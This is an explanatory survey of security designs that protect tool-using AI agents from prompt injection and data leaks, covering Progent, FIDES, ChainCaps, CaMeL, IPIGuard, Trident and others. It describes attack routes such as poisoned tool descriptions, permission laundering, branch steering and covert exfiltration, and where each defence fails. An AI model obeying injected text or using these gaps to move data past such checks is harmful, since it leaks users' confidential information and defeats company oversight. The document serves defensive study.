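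A sandbox confines a program to a fixed list of files and network addresses. This matters most for agents that run shell commands, since one command can start other programs and open files that don't appear in the command. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) explains why the right list is hard to choose. A request to a public website is usually harmless, but a request to the same site leaks data if the agent has put a salary in the web address. A fixed list must either allow both requests or block both.

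Asking the user to approve every action is a weak substitute for such limits. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

### Rules for individual calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker applies a policy made of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. A policy for the salary report could have four rules:

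- allow `read_file` if the path is that of the salary spreadsheet;
- allow `fetch_url` if the address is that of the pay survey;
- allow `summarize`;
- allow `send_email` if the recipient is the department heads' mailing list.

Progent applies any forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches neither. The checker is ordinary code, so the wording of a web page can't change its decision. If the pay survey led the assistant to try to email a stranger, the call would match no rule and be blocked. The assistant would receive an error message and could carry on with the report.

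Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long. Progent has a language model write them from the request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside data. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read other emails and post to Slack.

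A hostile email could ask for extra permissions in the same way, so Progent checks each proposed policy with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement always holds. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy needs approval if it would allow any call that the old one blocked. Between approvals, the agent's permissions therefore cannot grow, even if hostile text has influenced the model that writes the rules.

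With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues accepted every request for more permissions in these tests. When a person reviewed the first AgentDojo policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates included a request for more permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

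Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The model that writes the policy has to read tool descriptions, which Shi and colleagues assume are trustworthy. A poisoned description could therefore influence the first policy, which takes effect without approval unless the company asks for a review.

### When the rules allow every call

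If the department heads' mailing list includes an outside consultant, the four rules still allow every call in the salary report. Salary data then leaves the company even though no attacker is involved.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering and introduces it with almost the same workflow. It cites ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 agent applications.

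The company needs a rule that blocks email to outside addresses only when the message is based on the salary data. Forbidding all outside email would also stop the assistant from sending a lunch order to a caterer. Progent's rules can't express this restriction, because they check a call's arguments but not where the text in them came from. Searching the message for salary figures wouldn't be reliable, because a sentence such as "our engineers earn 12% less than the market" contains no salary figure but still reveals something about pay.

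### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and uses that record to decide where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or list the people who may read the data.

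When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if human resources and finance may read salaries, and finance and department heads may read a budget plan, only finance may read a text based on both.

Before a tool call, FIDES can check two policies:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and its arguments, depend on trusted data alone.
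- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The confidentiality policy blocks the salary email to the consultant. The integrity policy blocks any email that the assistant decides to send after reading the pay survey, even if every recipient is allowed to see the salaries.

A company can require each call to satisfy both policies, or allow any call that satisfies either one. If either is enough, an agent that has read only trusted data may send secrets to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. This suits an employee who deliberately sends a contract to a new client. But the looser rule would also allow the email to the consultant if the assistant had used purchased pay data that the company trusts.

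The integrity policy would make the original assistant almost useless if the main model had to read the survey. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and stores its summary in another variable. The main model can put that variable in the body of an email without reading it. The policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted body, so the survey can't change where the email goes. The survey can still corrupt the summary, for example if it contains an instruction to leave the summary blank.

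In some tasks, the main model needs information from the hidden text before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to an item on a fixed list. A hostile page could still cause a wrong answer, but a "yes" can't contain a new instruction. CaMeL, a related design, also labels data but fixes the agent's plan in advance.

### What FIDES cost in completed tasks

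Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21, not to zero, because the main model could still open the variables. When the policy checks were added, no injection succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and found none was a real breach.

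The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear, so it can't assume it will get the same result.

The checks also prevented the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. The table gives the share that it completed when nobody was attacking.

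| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks without hidden variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The three rows average about 84%, 42% and 50%. Hidden variables recovered some of the lost tasks, but a large gap remained. Some of the gap is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is supposed to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models may well lose less than the table suggests.

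Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the IT department forgot to label `fetch_url`, a stranger's web page would count as trusted. The department should check that every tool has labels before relying on the policies.

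### ChainCaps: a list of permitted destinations

A company's rules for data often depend on the type of destination as well as who will read the data. A company may let an employee view salaries on screen but not email them or save them to a shared folder. ChainCaps can express such rules by giving each value a budget, which is the set of destinations the value may still reach. It runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so developers don't have to change either.

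Each permission in a budget consists of an operation and a scope, such as sending email to addresses at the company or writing files in one folder. Permission for a broad scope covers every narrower scope within it.

Policy files called manifests describe the sources and tools. Init(*o*) is the initial budget of data from source *o*, and Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that tool *t*'s output may have. When the agent calls *t* with arguments *a*, the proxy uses those arguments to work out Req(*t*, *a*), the permission the call needs. For example, a call that emails one department head needs permission to send email to that person's address.

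The transfer rule sets the budget of a tool's output. If tool *t* uses the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ to produce *y*, then

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

The output keeps only the permissions that appear in every input's budget and in the tool's own limit.

The sink rule decides whether a call may go ahead. If *D*(*a*) is the set of values that contributed to the arguments, the proxy allows the call only if

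Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ *B*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*(*a*)

The proxy can't determine which part of the context led the model to write a particular argument, so it keeps one budget for the whole context. This budget is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read, and it applies to anything the model writes.

### The salary example

Suppose the company allows the assistant to display salary data to the employee but not to email it.

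| Item | May display | May email |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No |
| Pay survey | Yes | Yes |
| Limit for `summarize` | Yes | Yes |
| Resulting summary | Yes | No |

The transfer rule gives the summary this budget:

{display, email} ∩ {display} ∩ {display, email} = {display}

`send_email` needs permission to email, which the summary lacks, so the proxy blocks the call. The employee can still read the summary on screen. The assistant can't get around the restriction by translating or rewording the summary with another tool, because the new version can't have more permissions than the old one.

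The manifest for `fetch_url` should also list the tool as a sink. The assistant would then have to fetch the survey before opening the spreadsheet, as it would under Meta's one-way switch. If it read the salaries first, the context's budget would contain only display, and the proxy would block the web request.

### Why a chain of tools cannot add permissions

Jiang and colleagues prove a non-amplification theorem. If the proxy allows a call to a sink without an exception, every source that contributed to the call's arguments had permission to reach that sink from the start:

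Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every contributing source *o*

The proof starts with values that come directly from a source, which have that source's initial budget. Each tool's output gets a budget formed by intersection, so it can't have a permission that any input lacks. After any number of steps, a value's budget therefore contains only permissions that all its sources had initially. The sink rule requires the permission to be in the budget of every contributing value, so it must also be in every source's initial budget. The salary spreadsheet's initial budget doesn't include permission to email, so the proxy won't allow the assistant to email a summary of it, whatever sequence of tools produced the summary.

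Budgets also express the rules compactly. For ten sinks, a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries, while a system with one label per value would need 1,024 labels to cover every combination (2ᵐ for *m* sinks). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that richer label systems can express the same rules, and FIDES's lists of readers already do something similar for recipients.

### How ChainCaps performed

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a sink outside its budget or was used to authorise a call to one.

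| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call, far less than the time a model takes to respond. The researchers chose tasks that focus on this kind of failure, so the rates without ChainCaps don't estimate the risk in everyday office work.

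They also replayed recorded runs through ChainCaps and a simplified version of FIDES. In the GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks and the simplified FIDES blocked 16.1%. These percentages appear to be out of all 168 attack runs, including those in which the model never attempted the harmful step, so the other 40% probably weren't attacks that ChainCaps missed. The simplified FIDES gave each value a single level of secrecy. The real system can also list who may read each value, so it might have done better.

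ChainCaps's results depended heavily on the quality of the manifests. In a separate test, it blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests that followed a checklist, and 27.3% with naive manifests. The agent completed every ordinary task with the first two kinds of manifest, but only half with naive ones. The blocking rates would fit a test with as few as 11 attacks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between expert and naive manifests is large.

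The company can write the manifests from its inventory. ChainCaps includes a program that checks them for common mistakes, such as a source with no budget or a scope that covers every address. If a tool has no manifest, the proxy predicts from the tool's name and description whether it is a sink, and blocks it if so. This method found every sink in the researchers' collection of tools but also flagged many harmless tools.

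ChainCaps raised false alarms much more often on difficult ordinary tasks, wrongly blocking 45% of cases. One cause is that the context's budget never grows. If the assistant reads the salaries in the morning, it can't email the caterer in the afternoon. Jiang and colleagues reduced the rate to 20% with session isolation, which resets the context's budget at the start of each task. The harness must also clear the model's context then. Otherwise the salaries would remain in the context, but the proxy would no longer restrict where they could be sent.

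### Exceptions that release restricted data

The employee in human resources has a good reason to send the summary to the department heads. If this is routine, the company can expand the spreadsheet's initial budget to allow emails to those people. The budget should list their individual addresses, because the mailing list includes the consultant. If sending the summary is unusual, someone can approve an exception for this email. Security researchers call the release of restricted data "declassification".

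ChainCaps allows an exception through a signed, single-use token. The signature covers the specific request and the record of which data contributed to it. The token fails if the agent changes the recipient, adds data from another file or tries to reuse the token. A manager can therefore release one month's summary without also releasing the next month's.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) binds each approval to one exact call, including all its arguments. The approval doesn't change the data's label, so the next email containing the same data needs a new approval. The company also decides in advance what each approver may release. A manager might be allowed to release pay data to department heads but not to anyone outside the company.

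Approving one call at a time becomes tedious when a task has many steps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user can endorse untrusted data instead. In one example, an email contains ten tasks, and the agent would normally need approval for each. If the user endorses the whole email, its label changes to trusted, and one approval replaces ten. But if the user overlooked an eleventh task that an attacker had added, the agent could carry that out too.

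Prudentia, the agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, adds endorsement to FIDES and tells the model which policies apply so that it can plan around them. This reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent of endorsement for confidential data because whether it's acceptable to disclose a salary, for example, depends on the recipient and the situation. For such data, Prudentia still asks for approval of each call.

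An agent needs fewer exceptions if untrusted text stays out of its main context. In APPA, the agent can open a temporary copy of the conversation, read a web page there and return only values in a format chosen beforehand. The harness then discards the copy. The office assistant could use this to extract typical salaries from the pay survey as numbers within a set range. An instruction or email address hidden in the survey couldn't reach the main conversation. The numbers could still be false, so the company would have to decide whether to trust them.

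Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 corporate tasks, each with several steps. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the runs with the temporary copies and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs across this benchmark and a second one, but those runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. Two configurations of FIDES did much worse on the corporate tasks, but their policies lacked some of the rules those tasks tested.

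### Effects the proxy cannot see

The ChainCaps theorem assumes that the manifests are correct and that the proxy can see the relevant data movements. A dishonest tool server can violate the first assumption by falsely claiming in its manifest that a tool's output is safe to send anywhere, and the second by secretly copying the data it receives to someone else. The company can write the manifests itself, but it can't see what happens on the outside firm's server. The safest approach is to treat any remote tool as a sink for everything in its arguments, so that the proxy never sends salary data to it.

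An agent's choice of action can also reveal a secret. If the assistant contacts a recruitment site only when salaries are below the market, anyone who sees the request can infer that they are, even though the request contains no salary data. Neither ChainCaps nor FIDES prevents this. Costa and colleagues argue that a complete defence would be too restrictive, because once the agent had read secret data, the defence would essentially forbid any action an outsider could observe.

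Most of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps used indirect injection, shell commands or scripts saved for later. An agent might write restricted data into a script, and another program might run that script where the proxy can't monitor it. ChainCaps also can't track data that passes from one program to another within a single shell command.

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues built for agents that use a shell, covers some of these cases. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command opens, and checks network requests before they leave. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them against the policy. Labels stay attached to files between sessions, so a script containing salary data remains restricted when a later command reads it.

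Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on the assumption that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote as soon as it read hostile text. With no human to approve exceptions, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks and completed 58.8% of ordinary knowledge-work tasks. A permissive sandbox completed 94.1% of those tasks but stopped none of the 51 attacks tried against it.

In a second test, an ideal approver rejected every harmful action and allowed the rest. Flowsh completed 88.2% of the tasks, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The permissive sandbox needed 6.7 because it had to request approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. Real people would make mistakes that the ideal approver did not. But in 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request was about the attack, so a real user would not have had to click through harmless requests first. The checks increased the time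 for each command from under 0.1 seconds to between 0.4 and 1 second.

Flowsh depends on correct labels. In these tests, it treated package registries as trusted, so a company that uses the same setting still needs an approved list of packages.

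## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

A harness that uses labels and budgets lets the model propose any tool call, then blocks the harmful ones. A harness can instead fix the sequence of calls from the user's request alone, before the agent opens a document or web page. Text that the agent reads later can fill in values, such as the figures in a report, but can't add a step.

Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. An agent's control flow is which tools it calls and in what order, and its data flow is how values move between those calls. A fixed plan protects the control flow but not the data flow.

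### From a list of steps to two models

The simplest version is the plan-then-execute pattern, one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add a third call.

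Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model stores its answers in variables that the privileged model can use without seeing their contents. FIDES later also divided the work between two models.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that other researchers found in this pattern. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there even though it follows its plan exactly.

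### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL to fix this flaw, and described it in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent may make, with any loops and conditions.
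2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address. The privileged model never sees the answer.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries this record over to anything computed from the value. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the records for the arguments and allows or denies the call.

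CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are labels on data, like those in FIDES, not the access tokens Hardy proposed. In Bob's case, the label shows that the address came from the notes, so the system can ask the user before sending anything.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a plan, which describes what an agent can do to complete a task, from a policy, which describes what it is allowed to do. CaMeL needs policies as well as a program, which is its plan, because a correct plan can still send a document to the wrong address.

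CaMeL trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions. A poisoned description could therefore corrupt the program before the interpreter runs it, so the company still has to review its tools first.

### The office assistant with a fixed plan

Suppose the employee's request includes the address of the pay survey, and the harness takes the department heads' addresses from the company directory. The company's own copy of `summarize` uses a model without tools, so it can serve as the quarantined model. The privileged model might write this program, in which the names in capitals stand for values known at the start:

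```
survey   = fetch_url(PAY_SURVEY)
salaries = read_file(SALARY_SPREADSHEET)
summary  = summarize(salaries, survey)
send_email(to=DEPARTMENT_HEADS, body=summary)
```

The policy for `send_email` should require trusted addresses whose owners are allowed to see pay data. It must also allow untrusted text in the body, or it would block every summary that uses the survey.

| What text hidden in the pay survey tries to do | Result with the fixed plan |
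|---|---|
| Make the assistant open a folder of contracts | Fails, because no step opens it |
| Add an outside recipient | Fails, because the program sets the recipients before the assistant reads the survey |
| Send salaries out in a second web request | Fails, because the program makes one request, to a known address |
| Put a false market figure in the summary | Can succeed |
| Make the summary name individual employees and their pay | Can succeed, though only the department heads receive it |
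| Add an instruction aimed at the department heads' own assistants | Can succeed |

The company can prevent the last two by having the quarantined model return only numbers, as in APPA. The model could extract a median salary for each job from the survey, and ordinary code could then compare those medians with the spreadsheet. Even if the code rejected any median more than 20% away from last year's, the survey's author could still set it anywhere within that range.

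A fixed recipient doesn't help when the recipient is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that replies to an email with the information the sender wants. Hidden text in the email could lead the assistant to search for other sensitive material and encode it in the reply using invisible characters. The plan would still look normal because the user asked for a reply to that person. A policy on who may read each item could block the leak if the company had labelled the material correctly.

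Conditions in the program are another weak point. Suppose the employee also asks the assistant to email the finance director if salaries are below the market. Whether the program sends that email depends on the survey's figures, so a false figure can trigger or prevent it.

### Security and completed tasks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark. Other researchers later confirmed its security but measured lower completion rates. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), a rival defence, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). In tests for *Trident* (2026), a newer design, none of 909 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. CaMeL completed 42.3% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet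 4.5, while undefended agents completed 82.5% and 86.6%.

The GPT-4.1 result is better evidence of CaMeL's security, because 34.1% of the attacks succeeded against that model without a defence. None succeeded against undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5, so there were no successful attacks for CaMeL to prevent.

The completion rates come from different models and set-ups, which may explain much of the differences between them. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's policies also roughly halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, to 37.5%. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), so the fixed plan itself probably causes only a small part of the loss on this benchmark.

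### IPIGuard: a graph of tool calls

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model draw a graph instead of writing a program. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means the second call needs the first one's result. For the salary report, `read_file` and `fetch_url` both point to `summarize`, which points to `send_email`. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in missing arguments as results arrive.

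IPIGuard is more flexible than CaMeL because the agent may add calls while it runs, if they only read information. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 51.6% to 69.1%. An and colleagues consider these read-only calls safe even if hostile text prompted them. That isn't true of `fetch_url`, which is also a sink. The company should therefore classify it as a tool that acts on the outside world, so that the agent can't add calls to it.

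The graph alone can't protect an argument that the agent fills in after reading hostile text. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, an injected instruction could supply a different account number. To counter this, IPIGuard tells the model to write a separate tool call for any instruction it finds in the data, then returns a fake confirmation without executing the call. The model can then fill in the details of the real payment as though it had already dealt with the instruction.

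IPIGuard cut the average success rate of four published types of attack on GPT-4o-mini from 13.2% to 0.7%. In the main test, the agent completed 67.0% of ordinary tasks with IPIGuard and 68.0% without a defence, but IPIGuard more than doubled the number of input tokens used. IPIGuard's decoy relies on the model's behaviour, and An and colleagues didn't test attacks written specifically to defeat it. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, checks where an argument came from regardless of what the model does.

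*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the agent works normally and a checker compares its tool calls with a plan from an isolated planner. The planner doesn't read the documents, so it can't check whether an argument taken from them is correct, a gap the paper acknowledges.

### Proposals for company use

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the system's policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions into three tiers to reduce the number of requests. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check. Changing something within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any argument was untrusted. Sending email or money would need the full checks and multi-factor approval, so someone would still have to approve the monthly salary email.

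They also want to screen the user's request, since an employee may paste in hostile text, and to scan the agent's answers for instructions that a person might follow. Both scans would have the weaknesses of other filters. A more distinctive proposal is to label files that users upload, so that policies can prevent the files' contents from being used in irreversible actions.

Tallam and Miller also point out that a program can leak a secret through the number of calls it makes. If the office assistant fetched one web page for each employee paid below the market, the site's owner could count the requests and learn how many such employees there are. Combining the requests into one would hide the number. To save time and money, a company could store plans for common user requests and use ordinary code to read structured data such as JSON. Tallam and Miller report that these two measures cut token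 use and delay by up to half in internal tests, but they don't report how the whole set of changes would affect CaMeL's security or completion rate.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It maps the program's possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeL alone would find the violation only when it reached the forbidden call, and earlier steps might already have changed something by then. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

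### When one agent instructs another

A company that splits the office assistant into several agents can lose CaMeL's protection, even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents handling job applications. One read a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack, but the summary still contained a hostile instruction from the database. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

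The agents in this test had no policies on data, but policies might not have helped, because the messaging agent's program contained the address and the applicants' details as ordinary text, with no label showing that either came from the database.

Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels. The change reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

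### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They normally look before every action, which seems incompatible with a planner that is not allowed to see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a program with a branch for each situation it expects. A quarantined model describes the screen, a check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

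Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The second figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt worked. On a real computer, a failed attempt might also have changed files or settings.

An attacker can still choose which branch of the program runs, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its program included a step for closing such notices. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model verify each click, but some attacks got past both checks. Policies are also harder to write for these agents than for the office assistant, because a click at certain coordinates lacks the clear meaning of a call like `send_email`.

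### When the next step depends on the data

*Trident* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a caterer asks for in an email. The user mentions an invoice and a few pending requests but doesn't say what the requests are, so CaMeL would have to write its program without knowing which steps to include.

Li and colleagues built 60 tasks of this kind, each with at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page asking the user to log in. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53.3%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning, so the results show a limit of the method but can't be used to predict how CaMeL would do on a company's usual work.

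The office assistant would have the same trouble with useful text. If a notice on the survey's page gave a new location for this year's figures, the assistant would still use the old ones. If the head of human resources had added a note to the spreadsheet approving the finance director as a recipient, the assistant would ignore it, just as it would a forged one. Fixing the plan avoids one of the two errors Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, following a malicious instruction, by always making the other, ignoring a legitimate one.

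The designers disagree about how much this matters. An and colleagues think users should avoid telling an agent to act on outside content, because a hostile instruction then looks like part of the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. Foerster and colleagues argue that a good planner can anticipate many apparent surprises. For instance, the office assistant's program could include a branch that follows a link to newer figures on the same site. None of these replies solves the problem of the caterer's email, where the user wants the agent to act on requests that nobody has anticipated.

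*Trident* relaxes the fixed plan for such cases. Its planner may choose new steps as it goes, but it learns about untrusted text only through answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no, or one of three approved vendors. Other software counts how much these answers could reveal. A choice among *k* answers costs log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit and a choice of three vendors about 1.58. If *β* is the limit for answers and *σ* the limit for other signals, such as whether a call failed, then

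number of different courses of action an attacker can cause ≤ 2^(*β* + *σ*)

With both limits at zero, the attacker can't change the sequence of actions, as with a fixed plan that has no branches. In practice the limits have to be much higher, because the median run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for other signals. A total limit of 24 bits would allow about 16.8 million courses of action. The limits never took effect in the main tests, so the protection there came from hiding the text, from policies and from users' approval.

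On 45 new tasks, nearly all of which depended on untrusted content, *Trident*'s agent completed 54% to 74% of runs under attack, depending on the model. CaMeL completed 9% to 10% with the two models tested. The comparison favours *Trident* because its agent could ask the user to approve a blocked call, and the testers granted every request, whereas CaMeL had to stop. Approvals raised FIDES's completion rate from 3.3% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They might also help CaMeL, but they can't add a step missing from its program.

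No attack on these tasks succeeded against *Trident*'s agent if the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's call. If the user approved every request, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. The agent asked for approval about once per run.

### Which requests suit a fixed plan

*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content, which is a practical way to decide where to use a fixed plan.

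| Type of request | Example | Is a fixed plan suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one I have typed here | Yes |
| Parameter-open: the user names the action, but a document supplies a detail | Pay the bill in this file | Yes, if a trusted record or the user can confirm the payee and amount |
| Action-open: a document decides what to do | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | No |

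A fixed plan suits the salary report well because the employee knows the steps and recipients in advance. It would also suit an unattended nightly version, as long as a wrong market figure would do little harm or someone checked the figures before acting on them.

For an action-open request, the company can split the work into two steps. The assistant first shows the to-do list without acting on it. The user then picks the tasks and types them as new requests, and the assistant writes a separate plan for each. This takes the user a little longer, and it works only if they notice any task an attacker has added.

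## Enforcing the order of actions

A fixed plan suits the salary report, but some agents have to choose their next step as they go. A customer-service agent, for example, can't know in advance what a customer will ask for. The company that runs it can let the model choose the steps but set rules for their sequence, such as requiring it to identify a customer before it opens an order. A checker outside the model records the agent's calls and refuses any new call that would break a rule.

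### The same two calls in a different order

If the office assistant opens the salary spreadsheet before emailing an outside consultant, the email can leak the salaries, which it can't do if the assistant sends it before reading them. Both runs use the same two tools, and a checker that considers each call separately may allow both. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that agents can cause harm through a series of calls that each look harmless.

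ChainCaps's sink budgets would also block the leak, since they follow the salary data into the email. But they can't enforce the many ordering rules that don't depend on where data goes, such as identifying a customer before cancelling an order or making a backup before deleting a file.

### Kinds of ordering rule

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Required predecessor | Identify the customer before opening an order |
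| Forbidden successor | After opening the salary spreadsheet, make no web requests |
| Check before an irreversible step | Before deleting a file, confirm that a backup exists |
| No consequential action after untrusted input | After reading a web page, send no email until the employee confirms it |

The ban on web requests is easy to add because it doesn't require labels on the data. Like Meta's one-way switch, it requires the assistant to fetch the pay survey before opening the spreadsheet.

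The last rule in the table needs its exception for confirmed emails, or it would block every salary report.

Language models are unreliable at checking the order of actions. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a complete record of events satisfied simple ordering rules. Accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew from 1 to 20. An ordinary program that keeps a list of past calls doesn't have this weakness.

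### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced an early rule system for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to inspect the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or make the model reconsider.

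With hand-written rules, AgentSpec caught risky programs in more than 90% of cases in a test of coding agents. In a test of household robots, it prevented every hazardous action, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from the test's own risk descriptions, so the coding result shows how well rules can catch risks known in advance but provides little evidence about unforeseen ones. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a sample of the cases, and these caught 87.3% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

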